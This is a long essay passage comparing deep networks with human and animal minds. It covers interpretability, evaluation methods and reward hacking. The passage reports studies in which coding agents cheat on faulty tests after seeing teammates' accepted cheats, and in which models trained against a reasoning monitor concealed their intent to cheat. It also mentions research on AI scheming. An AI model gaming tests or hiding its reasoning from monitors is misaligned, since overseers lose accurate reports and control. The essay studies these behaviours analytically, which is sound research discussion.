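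An experimenter can check a stated reason by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this with AI agents that could cheat on programming problems after seeing a teammate's cheat. In their written reasoning, agents often said they were copying the cheat because the team's record showed it as accepted. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied fell from 96% to 68%. Acceptance therefore influenced the agents, but most copied the cheat even after it was reversed. Vaid trusts this kind of experiment more than the written reasoning, citing studies from 2023 and 2025 which found that such reasoning can omit the actual causes of a model's behaviour.

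Training can make the reasoning even less informative. In a 2025 study that Vaid describes, Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read a model's reasoning and could detect cheating. When they made the monitor part of the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed their intention to cheat. This fits the theories Buckner cites that people's need for approval shapes what they say about their reasons.

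### Whether single neurons are readable

Researchers who have a network's files can also ignore its outputs and record every internal value, which nobody can do with a living brain. For years this approach seemed unpromising because single units, or neurons, often responded to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata published in October 2026, argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that about 7% more have two related jobs. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable,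 using older tools and an older model. The new figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them respond. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model responded both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to have two unrelated functions judging by its inputs alone, but it added the name "John" in both cases.

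If these findings hold up, they weaken the black-box charge more than Buckner's own argument does. He argued that brains are just as hard to interpret, and thought that single neurons in the primate brain probably have no intelligible function. Most neurons in a language model apparently have one, so in this respect networks may be easier to understand than brains. Cammarata re-examined an early version of Inception, the kind of network that produced the pig-snails, and attributed much of the apparent confusion to its design and the weak tools of the time. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

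Someone could know what each neuron does and still not know why a model gave a particular answer. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the neurons generally represented related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each piece of text to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A full causal account of one answer could therefore be too long for anyone to follow, even if every part were readable.

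A single internal pattern can also have several effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Readable neurons also only partly help people decide when to trust a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

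### Boats, cheetahs and copper statues

In reinforcement learning, programmers train a network with a reward signal, such as a game score, that measures its performance. Critics complain that networks trained this way often resort to reward hacking. OpenAI researchers trained a network on the boat-racing game Coast Runners, and it learned to turn in tight circles off the course, collecting bonus items that kept reappearing, without ever finishing the race. Another network, rewarded for moving a simulated two-dimensional cheetah forward, learned to make it fall over and flop along on its back by flailing its legs in the air. Critics say such tricks show that the networks lack common sense and do not understand the problem.

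Buckner answers that people behave the same way in badly designed environments. In the role-playing game Fallout 4, players can earn a little experience from each copper statue of a baseball player they build, then dismantle it and build another. Players have done this for twelve hours, filling an abandoned town with tens of thousands of statues. Nobody concludes that they have misunderstood the game. Designers usually respond by changing the rewards, which can take an experienced team dozens of attempts. Buckner sees the same behaviour wherever a number stands in for something harder to measure. Students chase grade point averages, and academics chase the h-index, a score based on how often others cite their papers. The learning or research that the number was meant to track sometimes suffers as a result.

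The Fallout players know what the game is about, can play it normally, and discuss their tricks on message boards as exploits, whereas the boat network had only its score to learn from. Its circling may reflect a lack of competence, while the players' statue-building plainly does not. Buckner could fairly defend the network by replying that nobody gave it a chance to learn what a race is for, but this defence would also make the two cases less alike.

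Buckner credits natural selection with whatever protection people have against reward hacking. He argues that it gave them a body and a brain that respond to many signals at once, and doubts that it gave them a simple learning rule. He recommends that engineers copy this by adding signals modelled on fatigue, digestion, anxiety, surprise, tissue damage, emotion and social cues such as praise or embarrassment. A simulated cheetah that suffered damage whenever it landed on its back would have had a reason to stay on its feet. He suggests that the solution for both people and networks may be to improve the environments in which they learn instead of blaming the learner. But learners can also start to chase the added signals. Social media likes are a social cue, and Buckner lists them among the numbers that people pursue too far.

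### Cheating among AI agents

Vaid's experiments show how much an agent's surroundings can matter after training. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Unlike the boat, these agents had the intended task in writing. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

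Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of the agents, including all those in the table below, used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The figures come from several experiments with somewhat different set-ups.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% (30 of 68) |
| A shared record containing only honest work | 4% |
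| A shared record containing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% (59 of 172) |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%.

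Much of this supports Buckner's emphasis on environments. The trouble began with a broken test, and a single sentence about acceptance made many agents cheat even though the model and the rule stayed the same. Vaid's suggested remedies also change the environment, by having the system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests and by getting warnings to the team before then.

The environment cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this. Buckner could count training as part of the environment in which a system learns, but a company choosing between two finished models would still have good reason to blame the one that cheats. Which models cheat most may also depend on the setting.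 Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments the first cheat was planted.

Vaid likens the agents to people, who break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. But the study had no human participants, and the agents may have copied the cheat simply because it gave them code that passed the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. Vaid also considers this explanation.

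### Whether a shared failing means a shared process

The same doubt applies to Buckner's human parallels, since a person and a network can fail in similar ways for different reasons. Guest and Martin (2023) explain the logical problem in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, a critique of brain research that uses networks as models. If a network does what people do, its output should correlate with human data, but inferring from such a correlation that the network does what people do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin compare two clocks with identical faces, one driven by cogs and the other by a microchip. Both tell the time, but studying the chip would not show how the cogs work.

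They also complain that researchers apply a double standard, treating a match with human behaviour as evidence that a network resembles the brain but attributing a mismatch on adversarial images to the network's training or design. Buckner is open to a similar complaint. When networks do worse than people, he often points to unequal training or unfair tests, and when both fail, he stresses the resemblance. Each response can be reasonable, but a critic might fairly ask what result he would accept as evidence of a deep difference.

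The point about the clocks does not undermine Buckner's rebuttals, because he intends them only to remove bad arguments for such a difference. He can show that people share a flaw without knowing what causes it in people or in AI systems.

Buckner goes further, however, when he calls networks an "unflattering" mirror in which people can see their own blemishes. People can learn something about why they chase grades from the circling boat only if similar processes produce both behaviours. Buckner himself says that comparisons should look for relevant underlying similarity, but the example of the Fallout players shows only a similar outcome.

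Buckner also concedes that there may be good reasons to demand more of deep learning systems than of people, but he sets that question aside because his subject is fair comparison. In practice, the question can matter more than the comparison. If a bank uses a network to refuse loans, the fact that its loan officers used to confabulate doesn't excuse it from explaining the refusals. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model has to worry about a weakness they all share, even if many of its employees would have cheated too.

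## Applying the method to language models

Buckner's 2021 article left language models for separate treatment. One difficulty is that comparative psychologists have fewer animal comparisons to draw on when studying language. Buckner thought the most likely default assumption was that humans are the only animals with recursive grammar, which lets speakers put phrases inside other phrases. Researchers who want to test a model's grammar therefore have no well-studied animal case to copy.

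Buckner has since taken up the subject with Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford. Their 2026 survey describes a polarised debate in which some researchers see real intelligence in a system and others see only pattern matching. They recommend gathering evidence from controlled behavioural tests and from causal interventions, in which researchers change a network's internal state to see whether its behaviour depends on that state. They also reject a popular argument that would make such experiments unnecessary.

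### What follows from predicting the next word

Language models are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Critics often conclude that models only predict tokens and therefore cannot reason, an inference that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. These critics overlook the later training that companies give their models, for example on answers that people have ranked. They also treat the goal of training as a full description of what the trained system does. Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, but animals do more than reproduce. A model might similarly acquire grammar or arithmetic because they help it predict text.

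Exposing the fallacy does not show that any model has these abilities, and how a model learned can still be useful evidence. For instance, researchers found that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely string of words than on an equivalent task with a more likely answer. Millière and Buckner also accept that mathematicians can sometimes prove in advance that a particular design cannot solve a certain problem. But for most abilities, they think researchers have to study the trained model.

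### Why scores are weak evidence

A language model may score well on a test by relying on memory. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant database. Language models differ from this machine because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But a model's training data may have included the test's questions, or very similar ones. The model may also have learned a superficial pattern that happens to go with the right answers.

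Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* recommends memorisation as the "null hypothesis" when researchers evaluate an AI system. A null hypothesis stands until evidence defeats it, so this recommendation is close to the strong reading of Morgan's Canon, which Buckner rejects for animals. The case for it is better with language models, because researchers know that the models were trained on enormous amounts of relevant text and can reproduce some of it word for word, whereas a sceptic about ravens often has to guess what the birds learned earlier.

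A low score can also understate a model's ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' grammar in two ways. They asked the models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities the models gave to each sentence. The models often did better on the second test. A model may therefore follow a grammatical rule but have trouble answering questions about it, as many people do.

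### "The keys to the cabinet"

Millière and Buckner's main example is the agreement between a verb and its subject. Researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The subject is "keys", so "are" is correct. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would prefer "is". The sentence "The keys are here" could not distinguish this rule from agreement with the subject, because both rules give "are". The word "cabinet" is a control, like the covered windows in the raven experiment.

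Modern models generally do well on tests of this kind, but their training data may include many similar sentences, and "the keys to the cabinet" is a stock example in linguistics. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, avoided this problem by controlling all of their models' training data. For the agreement test, they trained small networks from scratch on 50,000 artificial sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun required the same verb form, as in "my zebra by the yak swims". (Millière and Buckner describe the subjects and verbs as adjacent, but other words could come between them.) They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules require different verb forms, such as "my zebra by the yaks", which is followed by "swims" if the verb agrees with the subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun.

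The training data contained no sentence that only the subject rule could explain, so the models could not have memorised the answer. Across five similar tasks, models trained to predict each next word consistently followed the structure of the sentence, while models with other training goals often did not. The training data also affected which rule the models used. They did not use the structural rule in a case where a grammar based on word order explained the training sentences better.

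Even a model that passes may have learned more than one rule. Ahuja and colleagues switched off selected parts of their networks and found that one part followed the subject rule and another followed the nearest noun. Both parts persisted throughout training, although the network as a whole behaved more like one of them. The competing part disappeared only when the team added training sentences that were inconsistent with its rule.

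Researchers can look for the source of the right answer with a probe, a simple classifier used to predict a property, such as singular or plural, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows the information is there, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with a sensitive enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but this would not mean the pond represents the word.

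Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, therefore erased the information and watched what happened. They used BERT, a Google model that learned to fill in hidden words in a text. At each layer, BERT represents a word as a list of 768 numbers, r. The probe estimated the probability that the word was singular as σ(θ·r + b), where θ and b are values that the probe learns and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Only the part of r that lies along the direction θ affects this estimate, so the team subtracted it:

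r′ = r − (θ·r / ‖θ‖²) θ

Another direction might still carry the same information, so the team trained a new probe on the altered numbers, removed that probe's direction too, and repeated this until no probe of this type could distinguish singular from plural.

BERT then became worse at choosing the verb, so it had been using the information. Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs. It passes the information from the noun to the verb between its third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence.

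The erasure does not show which rule BERT follows, because a model that matched verbs to the nearest noun would also need information about whether that noun was plural. Lasri and colleagues make no claim about BERT's command of syntax. A 2021 experiment by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, which Millière and Buckner describe, comes closer to identifying the rule. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", "that holds the keys" is a relative clause, and the verb "goes" has to agree with "boy", which is outside it. Ravfogel's team changed BERT's internal state so that it wrongly marked a word as inside or outside such a clause, and this affected the model's choice of verb. A model that matched verbs only to the nearest noun would not need information about clause boundaries.

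Many philosophers would want still more before saying that a network represents grammatical number, because a representation must be able to be wrong. Millière and Buckner suggest studying the model's mistakes. If it chooses a plural verb for a singular subject, a probe should find "plural" in its internal state, and changing that state to "singular" should correct the verb. They add that the wrong verb counts as a mistake about number only if some theory explains what the state is for, perhaps in terms of what training selected it to do.

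### Giving models and people the same conditions

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two ways of underrating a model. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a model that fails a test always lacks the ability being tested, when some other feature of the task or the system may have caused the failure. Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a model lacks a genuine ability if it succeeds by a different method from the one people use. The journal version (Rathkopf and Millière 2026) appeared in June.

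A small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add illustrates both errors. It learned clock addition, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network turned each number into a rotation around a circle and combined the rotations by trigonometry. People do not add this way, but the method worked on sums outside the training data, unlike a memorised list of answers. The network developed this method some time before its scores on new sums improved, and the scores lagged because memorised answers were still interfering. Anyone who judged the network by its scores during that period would have missed its ability to add.

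Unequal preparation can have the same effect. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at making verbs agree across several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received only the test sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models did as well as the people or better once Lampinen put a few examples in their prompts. The models also handled deeper nesting than the people had been tested on. Buckner criticises similarly unequal tests of children and chimpanzees.

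Allowances like this need a limit, or no failure could ever count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its ordinary successes. This test is hard to apply without looking inside the model, as a dispute about analogies shows. In an earlier study, GPT-3 matched or beat people at puzzles such as "abc changes to abd; what should pqrs change to?" When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell rearranged the alphabet and explained the new order, people did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to make analogies. The scores also fit the reply from the earlier study's researchers, who said the new puzzles required counting along the alphabet, which the models did badly.

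A limit on how much a model can write can also affect its test results. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2025 that a model did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when it could write more of these steps. A failure under a tight limit is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot solve the problem.

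Buckner does not discuss such cases, but an imagined one shows how his rules might apply. Suppose that a model solves every task in a reasoning test with a set-up adapted for it, but only 70% of them with the standard set-up. At least some of its failures would come from the test conditions. How much credit the model deserved for the perfect score would depend on what the adaptation supplied. If the adaptation only presented the tasks in a form that the model handles well, the case would resemble Lampinen's examples. If it did some of the reasoning, the model and the set-up would share the credit. The lower score would still be the better guide for someone who planned to use the model without special preparation.

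Stricter scoring can also lower a result. Suppose another model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% when it must answer each one correctly five times in a row. A person who slipped at random on 3% of tries would show the same drop, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model fails to understand particular questions.

A fair comparison would score people by the same rule, since their scores might fall too. Using only questions that some model had already answered wrongly would be a sensible way to find weaknesses but a poor way to compare overall ability.

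### Similar proposals with a different emphasis

Other researchers have turned to animal psychology too. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) defend the "cognition thesis" that systems with very different structures can have cognition if their parts are suitably arranged. They warn equally against crediting AI systems with too much and too little. For example, early studies suggested that dogs could not keep track of a hidden object, but the dogs had been distracted by the container used to move it. Language models likewise struggled to add large numbers partly because of how the software split the digits into tokens, and they did much better when researchers split the digits from right to left.

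Voudouris and colleagues pay less attention than Buckner to exaggerated ideas of human performance. They also disagree with him about adversarial images. They compare image-recognition networks to Clever Hans, because the networks rely on superficial features and fail when those features change. They cite Ilyas and colleagues in support, but Buckner uses the same work to argue that such features may be real patterns that people cannot see. Both readings fit the experiment, since a pattern can be real and still be a fragile basis for recognising a cat.

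Mitchell, a computer scientist, presented six principles in a keynote at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and in the paper *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*. She says researchers should watch for their own anthropomorphism, test rival explanations, vary the test items, investigate mechanisms, separate performance from competence, and study errors and negative results. She emphasizes repeated attempts to overturn a finding more than Buckner does. In 2007, for instance, psychologists reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. A second team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced only in the helping scene, and found that babies tended to choose the puppet from whichever scene included the bouncing. The original researchers disputed this with new experiments, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no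 significant preference for the helper.

Mitchell is also more worried about overrating models. Her group gave people and three AI models simple visual puzzles and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. When their answers were correct, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. The rest of the models' rules were wrong or relied on unintended features, such as the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzles. Mitchell reports that these rules almost always matched the models' answers, although models' explanations of themselves are often unreliable. When the group presented the puzzles as images, however, the models sometimes failed to apply a rule they had stated correctly, for example because they misjudged the size of the grid.

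### Models that have learned from human behaviour

The most serious objection to borrowing methods from animal research is that language models learn from human text. Unlike a raven that guards its food near an open peephole, a language model is trained on countless descriptions of what people say and do when they are afraid, in pain or aware of someone else's mistake, and on many of the tests that psychologists use. It can therefore show the behaviour that a test is designed to detect without having whatever produces that behaviour in people. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, who write about which beings can feel, call this problem "gaming", though ordinary training on human text is enough to cause it, without any deception.

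New test questions can show that a model has not memorised a particular answer, but it may still have learned how people generally respond in such situations. Buckner's fair criteria for animals also usually exclude verbal answers, which are nearly all that a language model produces.

How much this matters depends on the ability. If a model adds correctly or makes verbs agree with their subjects in every kind of new case, it has that ability, wherever it learned it. A report of pain, by contrast, interests researchers only as evidence of actual pain. Reasoning falls somewhere between these cases. Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models, like people, more readily accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable. The models might reason in a similar way to people, or they might have picked up the bias from text written by people who have it.

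Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a good place to start looking, but that researchers should not require a language model to match them in every respect, even though it was trained on human text.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) draws a related warning from the history of ape-language research. It compares that research with recent studies of whether AI systems "scheme", meaning secretly pursue goals their developers do not want. In the 1970s, researchers who taught signs to apes relied heavily on striking anecdotes, read human traits into the animals and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming. The chimpanzee Nim seemed to form sentences until his teachers studied video recordings and found that he was often repeating signs they had just made, and language models have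 had far more human behaviour to imitate than Nim did.

Causal interventions are a good way to test whether a model has only memorised its answers. In one experiment, researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a pattern of internal activity that tracked the pieces on the board. When they altered this pattern to change one square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. A stored list of games could not easily explain this. But Millière and Buckner report later evidence that the network relied on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent model of the game.

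Interventions do less to answer the objection about gaming. A model that had merely learned to write like a frightened person would also have internal states that caused this writing, and switching them off would stop it. The experiment would identify the cause of the words without showing that the model felt anything. Researchers know what a state has to do to count as tracking grammatical number, but they have no comparable agreement about fear.

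Millière and Buckner note that interventions can also mislead researchers when a change affects behaviour through an unintended route. Interventions usually require full access to a network's connection strengths, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private for their leading models. Outside researchers can intervene on BERT or Othello-GPT, but they mostly have to rely on behaviour to study the models with the highest scores.
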